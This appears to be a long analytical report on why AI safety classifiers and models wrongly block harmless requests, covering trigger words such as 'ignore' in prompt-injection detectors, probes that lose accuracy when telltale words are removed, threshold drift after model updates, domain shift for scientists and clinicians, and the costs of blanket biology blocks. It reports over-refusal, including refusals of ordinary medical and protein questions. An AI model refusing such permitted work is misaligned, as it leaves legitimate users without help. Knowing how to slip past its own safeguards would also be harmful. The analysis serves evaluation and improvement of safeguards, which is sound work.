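Different harm words move Qwen3.5-4B's activations largely in the same direction. The shared part, μ, made up 30% of the differences in activations, measured by squared length, while the parts specific to individual words made up only 15%. Zhang and colleagues calculated the shared direction from some of the prompts and words and tested it on others. The further a new word moved the activations along this direction, the more refusals tended to rise, with a rank correlation of 0.65 after they adjusted for differences between prompts and between words.

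The shift in activations could still be a by-product of something else that causes refusals. To test this, the team took prompts with no harm word added and moved their activations along the shared direction by one and a half times the average shift. Refusals rose in all eight models, by 4 to 39 points, while random changes of the same size moved refusals by no more than 2 points. This is strong evidence that the shared shift causes refusals in these models, though it explains much less of the behaviour in some than in others.

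### Scores for 71,583 words

Zhang and colleagues then added each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tends to refuse, and measured how far each word moved the activations along the direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest. "Bomb" was at the 97th percentile and "meth" at the 98th.

When the team repeated the scan on 40 harmless prompts that the model almost never refuses, "bomb" fell to the 70th percentile and "meth" to the 42nd. The rankings from the two scans had a correlation of only 0.32. A word's score therefore depends heavily on the text around it. "Meth" has a large effect in a prompt that the model is already likely to refuse, but only an average effect elsewhere. The rankings also vary between models, although 60 words are in the top 1% for all eight.

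The paper doesn't rank chemical or biological terms separately. The only ones it mentions besides "meth" are "proteins" and "phytoplankton", which scored high on the ordinary prompts but left refusals unchanged when the researchers tested them. So a word can shift the activations without changing whether the model refuses. The team has released its full tables, but the scan covered only frequent English words and words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, which excludes SMILES strings, CAS numbers and probably most compound names.

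All eight models are open, and every prompt and word is in English. More importantly for safety classifiers, the refusals come from the main model. A separate classifier is trained on different data and could be more or less sensitive to words.

### Trigger words in separate classifiers

Separate classifiers also rely on individual words. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha et al., 2025) found that guard models often depend on keywords that happened to coincide with certain labels in training, and that they perform much worse when the keywords change.

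The most detailed measurements come from a related task, detecting prompt injections. An injection is text, often hidden in a document or web page, meant to override a model's instructions. Many injections include an instruction to ignore what came before, so "ignore" is far more common in attacks than in ordinary text. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) looked for such trigger words by comparing word frequencies in attacks and ordinary text, then had a language model and three security specialists filter the list. They used the trigger words to build NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three of them. In a typical prompt, a programmer asks whether to ignore a warning.

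The table shows the share of prompts that each system flagged. J here is the rate for attacks minus the rate for harmless prompts with trigger words.

| System | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless, with trigger words | Attacks | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% | −0.02 |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% | 91.5% | −0.03 |
| Fmops | 65.4% | 94.4% | 93.5% | −0.01 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% | 0.05 |
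| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 13.3% | 79.1% | 0.66 |
| InjecGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% | 0.65 |

The first four systems are open detectors built for this task, and on these prompts they can hardly tell an attack from a harmless sentence with the same vocabulary. Trigger words explain only part of this, since Meta's PromptGuard also flagged nearly three quarters of the ordinary harmless prompts. All four detectors flagged harmless prompts more often when trigger words were present, by 26 to 30 percentage points. That gap is a better estimate of the words' effect, although the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways.

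Newer guard models are less affected. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the share of NotInject prompts flagged by the guard model Granite rises from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three. For Qwen3Guard it rises from 0% to 3.5%, and for WildGuard from 0.9% to 2.7%. Each group has 113 prompts, so WildGuard's increase is two prompts. These are general guard models, and a guard that doesn't check for injections can do well on NotInject without being able to tell harmless prompts from attacks. Llama Guard 3, for example, flags almost none of the harmless prompts but misses most of the attacks.

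*GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its model flagged harmless prompts because they contained words such as "charge" and "punish". It also reports that a notable portion of the false positives were prompts that arguably deserved a flag and were mislabeled in the benchmark.

### Finding the words that carry too much weight

Li and Liu illustrate the fault with a map of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on other words as it processes a text. ProtectAI v2 concentrates its attention on "ignore" and flags the sentence, whereas their own detector spreads its attention evenly. But an even spread doesn't prove that a classifier lacks the fault. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B gave no more attention to a harm word than to its neutral partner, and that most of the shift towards refusal arose in other parts of the network.

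Li and Liu ran a more direct check by giving their detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token contains no attack, so any token that sets off the detector has too much weight. They generated 1,000 harmless examples from the tokens that set it off and retrained the detector from scratch. Its false positive rate on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks it caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%.

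Their results also suggest that a small amount of data can create the problem. At an earlier stage, they had added 435 examples of attacks in unusual formats, such as spreadsheets and log files, to roughly 76,000 other examples. The detector caught more attacks, but its false positive rate on NotInject rose from 24.8% to 35.7%.

Probes, such as the one that screens exchanges first in Anthropic's system, may have the same weakness. *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports that the AUC of simple safety probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the removal of telltale vocabulary. A probe with no information left would score about 0.5, so a score below 0.10 means that it ranked nearly every pair of prompts the wrong way round. The edited prompts probably contained misleading cues, so the test may exaggerate how far a probe's score would fall from losing keywords alone. It isn't known whether Anthropic's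 probe depends as heavily on vocabulary.

Classifiers also learn shortcuts other than alarming words. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* describes models that reject harmless content much more often when it comes late in a prompt. A shortcut can also make a guard model miss hazards. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, and found that none of its 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts had the label "harmful". Guard models trained on such data tend to treat refusal language as a sign that an answer is harmless. As in the "toxin" example, the shortcut arises because one kind of wording appears with only one label. Guards trained on a more varied set of safe answers were much less affected.

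### How much weight a dangerous name deserves

A classifier should still take individual words into account. A request that names a nerve agent is more likely to be dangerous than one that names aspirin, and a classifier that treated the two names alike would discard that evidence. Li and Liu found that this can make a detector miss more attacks. When they applied a standard method for suppressing shortcuts, the false positive rate on NotInject fell to 13.3%, almost as low as with their own method, but the detector caught only 65.5% of attacks, ten percentage points fewer than before.

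Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a name is worth. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is hazardous, and that the name of a certain agent appears in 10% of hazardous requests and 0.01% of harmless ones (all three figures are invented). The name is then 1,000 times as common in hazardous requests, and

odds that a request with the name is hazardous = (1 / 9,999) × 1,000 ≈ 1 / 10

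The name raises the probability that a request is hazardous from 0.01% to about 9%, but about ten in eleven requests that contain it are still harmless.

Blocking all eleven requests stops one hazard but wrongly blocks ten harmless requests. That is worthwhile if a missed hazard is more than ten times as bad as a wrongful block, and most people would say it is for a nerve agent. Blocking every request that contains "toxin" is much harder to justify. If the word is 20 times as common in hazardous requests as in harmless ones, only about one request in 500 that contains it is hazardous, so a missed hazard would have to be about 500 times as bad as a wrongful block. Some companies may accept even that ratio, but then the block is a policy choice rather than a classifier error.

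Even a very cautious company benefits from a classifier that uses more than the name, if the rest of each request shows which of the eleven is dangerous. A classifier therefore gives a word too much weight if it treats the word as stronger evidence of harm than it is in real traffic, or if nothing else in the request can change the verdict. The first fault arises easily because developers deliberately collect harmful examples, and a dangerous name may rarely appear among the harmless ones.

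Testers can look for the second fault by keeping the vocabulary and changing the purpose. Li, Xiong and colleagues' "intent inversion" questions do this, and o3's good results on them show that the task is possible despite the shared vocabulary. *HaloGuard 1.0* applies the same idea to training. Its data contains 155,769 harmless "twins" of harmful prompts, which keep the topic and, where possible, the alarming words but have a legitimate purpose.

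A dangerous name can't explain every block in the sciences, since Anthropic's models also refused many of the RefusalBench tasks on ordinary human proteins. Nor did any of the trigger-word tests above use the names of compounds. (The study of ChemGuard-MS, a classifier for chemistry discussed later, did insert such names.)

Rare identifiers are also harder for a classifier to learn from than words like "kill" and "toxin" because they appear so seldom in training data. A CAS number might appear three times, each time in a harmful example. It would then predict harm perfectly in the training data, but three examples are too few to rule out coincidence. The identifiers of most compounds never appear in the data, so the classifier has to judge requests containing them by their resemblance to other text.

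## Why does accuracy fall on text unlike the training data?

Judging requests by their resemblance to training examples works only when the requests are similar to those examples. Developers train most guard models on everyday chatbot conversations and on harmful requests that people or other models wrote for the purpose. A toxicologist's notes resemble neither, because they are dense and abbreviated and routinely mention lethal doses. Researchers use the term "domain shift" for this difference between a classifier's training text and the text it processes in use.

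Even familiar words can cause errors when a field gives them a specialist meaning. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "haircut", which in finance means a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk. A guard model that has learned only the everyday sense may let through a request to conceal haircuts from investors. Such a model can also raise false alarms when a harmless technical term contains an alarming word. A "suicide inhibitor", for instance, is a molecule that an enzyme converts into something that permanently disables the enzyme.

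### Inputs, base rates and labels

Moving a classifier from everyday chat to a laboratory can change the inputs, the base rate of hazards, or the right labels.

The text people write can change while the correct label for any given text stays the same. This change in the inputs is the kind most likely to raise the false positive rate, because the classifier was trained on few harmless examples of the new kind of text.

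If only the base rate changes, precision changes even though the true and false positive rates stay the same. The classifier in the first section's example had a precision of 1.9% when one request in 10,000 was hazardous. Its precision would be 66% if one in 100 were hazardous, and 99.5% if half were. Many test sets are about half hazardous, so a developer can measure excellent precision on one and still ship a classifier whose blocks are nearly all mistakes.

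The correct label for the same text can also change, as it did for everyday questions about lab results when Anthropic rewrote Fable 5's rules in August.

A virology institute could bring all of these changes at once. Its staff write differently from the public, a larger or smaller share of their requests may be hazardous, and a company might agree to different rules for a verified institution.

### How a 30% error rate fits inside a 0.4% average

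Suppose that, in a milder version of the first section's example, a classifier screens a million harmless requests. Specialists send 1% of them, and the classifier blocks 30% of those. It blocks 0.1% of the requests from everyone else.

| | Harmless requests | Blocked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 990 | 0.1% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,990 | 0.4% |

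Three quarters of the false alarms fall on the specialists, even though the overall rate looks good. Routine checks could easily miss this pattern, because a random sample of 1,000 harmless requests would contain about ten from specialists and about four false alarms in all, too few to show who is affected. The company could also halve the error rate for everyone else and report that the average had fallen to 0.35%, while the rate for specialists stayed the same.

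An average does put a ceiling on the rate for any one group. If R is the overall false positive rate and s is the group's share of harmless requests, then

group's false positive rate ≤ R / s

because the group can't have more false alarms than there are in total. Anthropic's figure for Sonnet 4.5, 0.05% of harmless queries, is low enough for this to be informative. A group that sent 1% of the harmless traffic can have had at most 5% of its requests refused. For a group that sent 0.1%, though, the ceiling is 50%.

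On average, the classifier blocks requests in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. A group that accounts for 4% of sessions could therefore meet a block in every one of them without contradicting that average. And if a session counts once no matter how many of its requests the classifier blocks, the average is the same whether a biologist loses one answer in a session or twenty.

### One threshold, two populations

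A developer might choose a threshold that blocks 1% of harmless everyday requests. The same threshold can block a very different share of harmless requests from specialists, even if the classifier is equally good at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones in both groups.

As an invented example, suppose that the scores of harmless everyday requests follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the scores of hazardous ones follow the same curve with a mean of 3. A threshold of 2.33 blocks 1% of the harmless requests. Now suppose that specialist vocabulary adds 1 to every score.

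| | Everyday requests | Specialist requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, harmless | 0 | 1 |
| Mean score, hazardous | 3 | 4 |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 9% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 95% |

AUC, which measures only the ranking, is the same within each group because both curves moved together. The false positive rate is nine times as high for specialists, but Youden's J rises from 0.74 to 0.86 because the classifier also catches more of their hazardous requests. Raising the threshold to 3.33 for specialists would bring their false positive rate back to 1%, but their true positive rate would fall to 75%. To do this, the company would need to know which requests come from specialists.

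A new threshold helps only if hazardous text still tends to score higher than harmless text when both are unlike the training data. In the "intent inversion" test described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a larger share of the harmless questions than of the hazardous ones. A uniform rise in scores can't produce that result if hazardous questions still tend to score higher, so the ranking was wrong (or, for some topics, the test didn't match Anthropic's policy). The protein-design results for Claude Opus 4.7 look more like the effect of a lower threshold. It refused every dual-use prompt, as Opus 4.6 had, and refused many more of the harmless ones than Opus 4.6 did.

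### A fixed threshold on an updated model

Scores can also change when the requests stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to flag harmful prompts from a language model's internal activations, and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates of public models and repeated two of them on a second set of prompts, for a total of 18 main comparisons.

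The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. No AUC changed by more than 0.006. The table shows four of the updates.

| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts flagged, before and after | AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
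| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruction-tuned | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiplier is slightly larger than the ratio of those two figures because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the data. Eight of the ten large rises came in the first phase of the study, which mostly compared raw base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The second phase used a different kind of update and a different input format, so the results don't show which of these made the rises milder.

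A developer who checked only the ranking would have noticed almost none of this. In a wider set of 156 comparisons, covering more layers of the models, a check based on AUC, which measures ranking, caught 1.9% of the cases in which the false positive rate changed by at least a factor of two.

To find out what had happened to the scores, Shire and Kim took each harmless prompt's old score and adjusted it for the change in average and spread:

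adjusted score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. In the second phase, the adjusted scores reproduced the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 comparisons. Adjusting for the mean alone did so in 73.0%. The updates had mostly shifted and stretched the scores, much as in the invented example.

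Such a change is easy to repair. When Shire and Kim reset the thresholds using 1,000 stored harmless prompts, the false positive rate returned to within 2% of its target in every first-phase comparison. But the reset also removed the extra detection. For the Mistral probe in the first row, the share of harmful prompts flagged fell from 79% to 35%, slightly below its original level.

Anthropic's first-stage probe also reads the main model's activations, so updating that model could in principle disturb the probe in the same way. But Shire and Kim make no claim about any deployed system, and a company that resets its thresholds with every release would avoid the problem.

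None of these shifts resembles a move to scientific text, because both sets of prompts are general safety collections and the prompts stayed fixed while the model changed. In a closer test, a side result, the researchers ran the Mistral probe on XSTest's harmless questions with alarming words, a kind of text that wasn't used to set the probe's threshold. The threshold was meant to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, but at one of the model's middle layers the probe flagged 5.3% of these questions before any update to the model and 48.0% afterward.

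Shire and Kim describe a concurrent anonymous study in which resetting a classifier's threshold restored the false positive rate only when the harmless prompts came from the population used to validate the original threshold. This suggests that resetting the threshold on everyday chat can't guarantee any particular false positive rate for chemists.

### Noticing a shift without labels

A company rarely knows the right label for live traffic, so it can't simply count errors. It can watch the scores instead. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored set from normal traffic, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

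D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 90% of the reference scores but only 55% of the recent scores are at or below 0.1, D is at least 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit that Leong set by running the monitor on harmless traffic.

Each test stream had 500 ordinary harmless prompts followed by 300 from a shifted collection. Four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random repetitions gave 800 test cells. The monitor succeeded in 694 of them (86.8%), raising an alarm after the shift began and staying quiet on a matching stream without a shift. With the 100-score window, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the shift began, on average. The monitor never missed a shift, and all 106 failures were false alarms, raised either before the shift began or on the stream without a shift.

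Leong's five collections contain paraphrased harmful prompts, harmful prompts in a mixture of languages, long composite texts, known attack prompts, and prompts with machine-generated endings. None resembles scientific writing. Most of the shifted prompts are also harmful, whereas the reference prompts are harmless, so the share of harmful prompts rises sharply as the wording changes. If a laboratory started using a chatbot, the wording would change, but the share of harmful prompts might stay almost the same. The 86.8% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often a monitor would notice that a classifier had begun to block scientists.

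In a smaller but more relevant experiment, Leong mixed the usual prompts with harmless general conversations, code, creative writing and long dialogues, then ran the monitor on one of the classifiers. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. After Leong reset the limit using the mixed traffic, the rate fell to 2.6%. The monitor responds to any change in the scores, so a new group of harmless users can trigger it just as a wave of attacks would.

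The classifier itself scored 62% of the creative-writing prompts as unsafe. Some may not have been harmless, since Leong removed them from the monitor test as "false-benign", but the rate is surprisingly high for a collection chosen as ordinary traffic. The rate for code may have been even higher. Leong planned for at least 5,000 prompts, 15% of them creative writing and 15% code, and 282 creative prompts and 74 code prompts remained after the removal. If Leong started with exactly 5,000, there were 750 of each. Removing 468 creative prompts would then give the published 62%, and removing 676 code prompts would give 90%. But Leong reports no rate for code and calls creative writing the main cause of the monitor's extra alarms, so the collection may have had few code prompts to begin with.

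Privacy restrictions can also keep companies from noticing errors in live traffic. In *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), three Microsoft researchers point out that privacy rules and contracts often forbid staff to read customers' requests. An operator can see what a classifier decided but not whether it was right. Business customers with confidential research seem especially likely to ask for such contracts, so false alarms in laboratories may be among the hardest to find.

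The team tested a partial remedy, a second model that estimates whether each verdict is correct. They trained it on 12 of the 13 public safety datasets at a time and tested it on the remaining one. For the guard model Granite Guardian, trusting every verdict was right 58% of the time, while the best estimator judged the verdicts correctly 84% of the time. Under stricter privacy rules, when the estimator received only a scrambled numerical fingerprint of each request, it scored 59%. The estimators' accuracy also varied sharply across the datasets, none of which consists of scientific text, so the estimators may be affected by domain shift themselves.

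### General guards on specialist text

Accuracy doesn't always fall in a new field. Choi and colleagues tested guard models on public safety benchmarks and on their own prompts about finance, medicine and law. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| Guard model | Average, six public benchmarks | All specialist prompts | Medical prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 68.4 | 17.3 | 38.5 |
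| Llama Guard | 69.7 | 59.3 | 41.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.9 | 71.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 72.2 |
| WildGuard | 84.2 | 84.4 | 81.0 |
| Aegis-Guard (defensive) | 75.5 | 82.9 | 77.7 |
| ExpGuard | 85.7 | 93.3 | 91.2 |

ShieldGemma's F1 score falls sharply, WildGuard's barely changes, and Aegis-Guard's rises. F1 also depends on the share of prompts that are hazardous, so small differences between the columns mean little.

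The test was built to find missed hazards, so it doesn't measure how often these guards block harmless questions from specialists. It does show that unfamiliar text can cause both missed hazards and false alarms. A classifier that relies on alarming everyday words will block a harmless question that contains them and pass a harmful one written entirely in jargon.

Choi and colleagues retrained their model, ExpGuard, without its specialist examples. Its F1 on the specialist prompts fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, while its average on the public benchmarks fell only from 85.7% to 85.1%. This is direct evidence that the training text matters. But the specialist training and test prompts came from the same process, in which GPT-4o wrote requests based on Wikipedia terms. Some of the eight-point drop may therefore reflect less familiarity with GPT-4o's style rather than with medicine or law.

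The best figures on false alarms in medical text come from Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*. They tested three small guard models and OpenAI's moderation filter on 1,100 harmful medical requests and 1,000 harmless exam questions from MedQA. The rates for harmful requests below are calculated from the published counts, because two of the printed percentages don't match them.

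| Classifier | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless questions blocked | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 98.6% | 7.4% | 0.91 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (3B) | 96.6% | 3.8% | 0.93 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 94.9% | 5.3% | 0.90 |
| OpenAI moderation | 46.0% | 0.2% | 0.46 |

The questions that Llama Guard wrongly blocked include one about easing breathlessness in dying patients and one about preventing sedatives from suppressing breathing in intensive care. A doctor might ask either on an ordinary working day. (They are much shorter than typical MedQA questions, which describe a patient at length, so the harmless set may have been more mixed than the paper states.)

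Without a matching test on everyday prompts, we can't tell whether 7.4% is higher than Llama Guard's usual rate. Li and Liu measured 4.8% for Llama Guard 3 on ordinary harmless prompts, but they used different prompts and possibly a different model size.

Nor is "medical text" a single domain. ShieldGemma caught nearly all of the harmful requests here but scored only 38.5% on the medical prompts in *ExpGuard*. The two tests used different sizes of the model, and their hazards differ as well. Here most of the harmful requests concern poisoning, overdose and other direct injury, while Choi and colleagues looked for risks that only someone with medical training would recognise. (Tests of general guards on chemical requests come later.)

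*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's first Prompt Guard, an attack detector, had a false positive rate of about 3.9% on attack-detection data unlike its training set. But the same detector flagged nearly three quarters of the ordinary harmless prompts in Li and Liu's test. Meta's page for the successor, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, recommends further training on data from the developer's own application for the best results. The page lists no false positive rates, and its only harmless example is "Hello, world!"

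The same page contains advice that could matter more for scientists than for most users. Prompt Guard 2 can read only 512 tokens at a time, so Meta recommends cutting longer prompts into segments and scanning each one. If each harmless segment has a false positive rate f, and one flag is enough to block the whole prompt, then a prompt of k segments has a false positive rate of

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

provided that the errors are independent. With f at 1%, a one-segment question has a 1% chance of a block, and a 20-segment paper has an 18% chance. Errors within one document probably go together, which would lower the second figure. Even so, long attachments give a classifier more chances to misfire, and chemical strings use up tokens quickly.

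### Commercial filters on clinical records

Cloud providers also put general content filters on the models they rent out. These filters screen for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, which hospital records routinely describe for good reasons.

Safety classifiers seem to rarely misfire on exam questions. *Evaluating Bard Gemini Pro and GPT-4 Vision Against Student Performance* (2024) includes Google's automatic safety ratings for 1,026 medical questions with images. The ratings put the chance of dangerous content at "negligible" for every question, and no more than five questions were rated "low" in any other category.

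Filters have done worse on real patient records. For *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models* (2024), researchers sent 200 emergency department notes to GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure service, and the content filter blocked three (1.5%). With so few notes, the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 4.3%. The team left the blocked notes out of the analysis. Even a low block rate can bias such a study's results, because notes about violence or self-harm may differ from the rest in ways that matter to it.

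Two developers describe similar trouble on Microsoft's support forum. Kovačič (2025) reports in *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Error When Processing Pharmaceutical Analysis Document* that the filter stopped software from classifying a medicine's quality-control document. In *Azure OpenAI*, Müller (2025) describes building a dictation tool for psychologists and psychiatrists, whose notes routinely record whether a patient is at risk of self-harm. The filter blocked the notes even after Müller had relaxed its settings as far as Microsoft allowed and requested an exemption. People post on support forums when something breaks, so neither post shows how often this happens.

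## How much of the overblocking is deliberate?

A company can knowingly let its classifier block harmless specialists. If one missed request might help someone start an epidemic, it can make sense to block many requests that are almost certainly harmless. Better training alone won't remove these blocks, because they are deliberate.

### The cost rule

Let p be the chance that a request is hazardous, given everything the classifier can tell about it. Let F be the cost of blocking a harmless request and M the cost of allowing a hazardous one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Allowing is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × M. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p) × F < p × M, which rearranges to

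p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false block are equally bad, the company should block a request when its chance of being hazardous is above one half. If a miss is 999 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1 / (1 + 999), or one in a thousand. The company should then block a request with a two-in-a-thousand chance of being hazardous, even though 998 of every 1,000 such requests are harmless.

The rule assumes that p is a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. If unfamiliar vocabulary raises the score of a toxicologist's request to 0.002 when the real probability is 0.0001, blocking the request is an error even by this very cautious standard.

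The rule also weights all misses equally, and all false blocks equally. In practice, a blocked homework question does far less harm than a stalled drug programme, and letting a textbook fact through barely helps a weapon-maker. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed the classifiers at extended help with weapons work rather than single, commonly available facts such as a nerve agent's formula, but said they might block such facts incidentally.

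Nor does the rule consider what people do after a block. Suppose that a share r of the harm happens anyway, because the user gets the same help from a less guarded model. Blocking then prevents only (1 − r) × M, and the threshold becomes

p > F / (F + (1 − r) × M)

If M is 999 times F, raising r from zero to 0.9 raises the threshold from one in 1,000 to about one in 100. Some models in RefusalBench answered nearly every openly harmful control prompt, so r is probably above zero. But Anthropic says Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities available nowhere else. If so, r is low for the most dangerous requests, and the most capable model needs the strictest classifier.

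A fallback to a weaker model lowers the threshold for blocking because it makes false blocks less harmful. If the weaker model's answer is good enough to cut F to a tenth, the threshold drops from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000. A company with a good fallback therefore has a reason to block more, as long as the weaker model doesn't help dangerous users much.

### Almost all of biology

Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model both safely and quickly. In August, it explained that a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months, so it launched with a very broad one and kept working on it. It expected legitimate biology users to be frustrated. The cost rule doesn't cover this choice, because it applies to one request at a time, whereas Anthropic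 was weighing biologists' access against everyone else's.

The rule does show how much caution a blanket block implies. If one biology request in n is hazardous and the classifier can't tell which, blocking them all is worthwhile only if missing the hazardous one is more than n − 1 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. With one hazardous request in 100,000, a miss would have to be about 100,000 times as bad as a false block. That ratio isn't absurd for a pandemic, but Anthropic has published neither its estimate of n nor the ratio it had in mind.

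For many users, a false block was a fairly minor inconvenience. At launch, apps with fallback sent requests that Fable 5 blocked to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Opus 4.8 refused hardly any of Okonkwo and colleagues' medical text questions, so users of those apps would have received answers to nearly all the ones Fable 5 refused.

Anthropic illustrates its policy with a diagram that arranges requests from clearly benign to clearly harmful. The classifier is meant to block harmful requests and the dual-use requests near that end of the diagram. Anthropic also blocks the requests next to the dual-use ones, which are very likely benign, "out of an abundance of caution". At launch, this safety margin included most harmless biology requests.

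Besides its purpose in the cost rule, such a margin makes the classifier harder to mislead. People who want dangerous help can disguise their requests as ordinary research, and if the classifier allowed everything up to the edge of the dual-use region, a slight misjudgment could let a hazard through.

### Training from rewritten rules

To narrow the margin, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to include detailed exemptions for harmless uses, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then used the rules to create new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

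Raising the old classifier's threshold would probably not have been enough. If the launch rules gave a question about a blood test the same label as a question about growing a virus, training did little to teach the classifier to tell them apart. A word like "antibody" became a spurious feature only when the rules exempted everyday medicine. Before that, it correctly indicated a request that Anthropic wanted to block.

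A classifier that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can block far fewer requests, even if the company is just as cautious. In this invented example, missing a harmful request is again 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, so the threshold for blocking is a one in 1,000 chance of harm.

| | Requests | Hazardous | Chance of hazard | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday biology | 80,000 | 2 | 1 in 40,000 | allow |
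| Research biology | 20,000 | 198 | about 1 in 100 | block |
| All biology, if the classifier can't separate the two | 100,000 | 200 | 1 in 500 | block |

A classifier that recognises only "biology" blocks all 100,000 requests, including 99,800 harmless ones. A classifier that can separate the two groups blocks only 20,000, of which 19,802 are harmless, but it misses two hazards. If each miss counts as 999 false blocks, the total falls from 99,800 to 19,802 + 2 × 999 = 21,800. The change is clearly worthwhile on these figures, although the two misses account for about 9% of the remaining total.

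### What fell by 85%

In its August post, Anthropic reported that the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in tests across its products. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, also reported an 85% cut in biology blocks. But in September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine.

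What the 85% drop means for research biologists depends on which requests it covers. If it covers all biology fallbacks, the requests still blocked, including research, amount to only about 15% of the original total. If it covers only elementary questions, research requests may be blocked as often as before.

Anthropic published no figure for missed hazards with the update. Its diagram shows the boundary moving towards the harmful end, which on its own would let more hazards through. Anthropic also says the classifier has become better at discerning subtle differences, and both could be true. Without the true positive rates before and after the update, outsiders can't calculate Youden's J for either version or tell how much of the 85% came from a better classifier and how much from a higher tolerance for risk.

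The update left virology, toxicology and molecular design blocked, and Anthropic wrote that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists. A biologist with one of these would still have had research questions redirected to an Opus model, and Anthropic confirmed in September that this would continue with Fable 5.1.

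### Access for verified scientists

Some researchers think companies should check the user instead of the request. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that keyword filters, output screening and other content-based blocks are badly suited to biology, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new protein will do. The paper mainly covers AI tools for designing proteins and predicting their structure. It proposes adapting the identity checks that banks use against money laundering, with research institutions vouching for their own scientists.

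The cost rule shows why verification could help. Suppose a request from the general public has a one-in-200 chance of being hazardous, and the odds are 100 times lower for a request from a verified scientist. The scientist's request then has about a one-in-20,000 chance of being hazardous. With the threshold at one in 1,000, the company should block the public request and answer the scientist's, even if the wording is identical.

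Anthropic's version is the Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic, it gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. Mythos and Fable are the same underlying models, so the programme unlocks the research biology that Fable redirects. All other safeguards stay on. As of September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. Life scientists can now apply for the latest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but they must still pass vetting to get access. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which may put off companies with confidential compounds.

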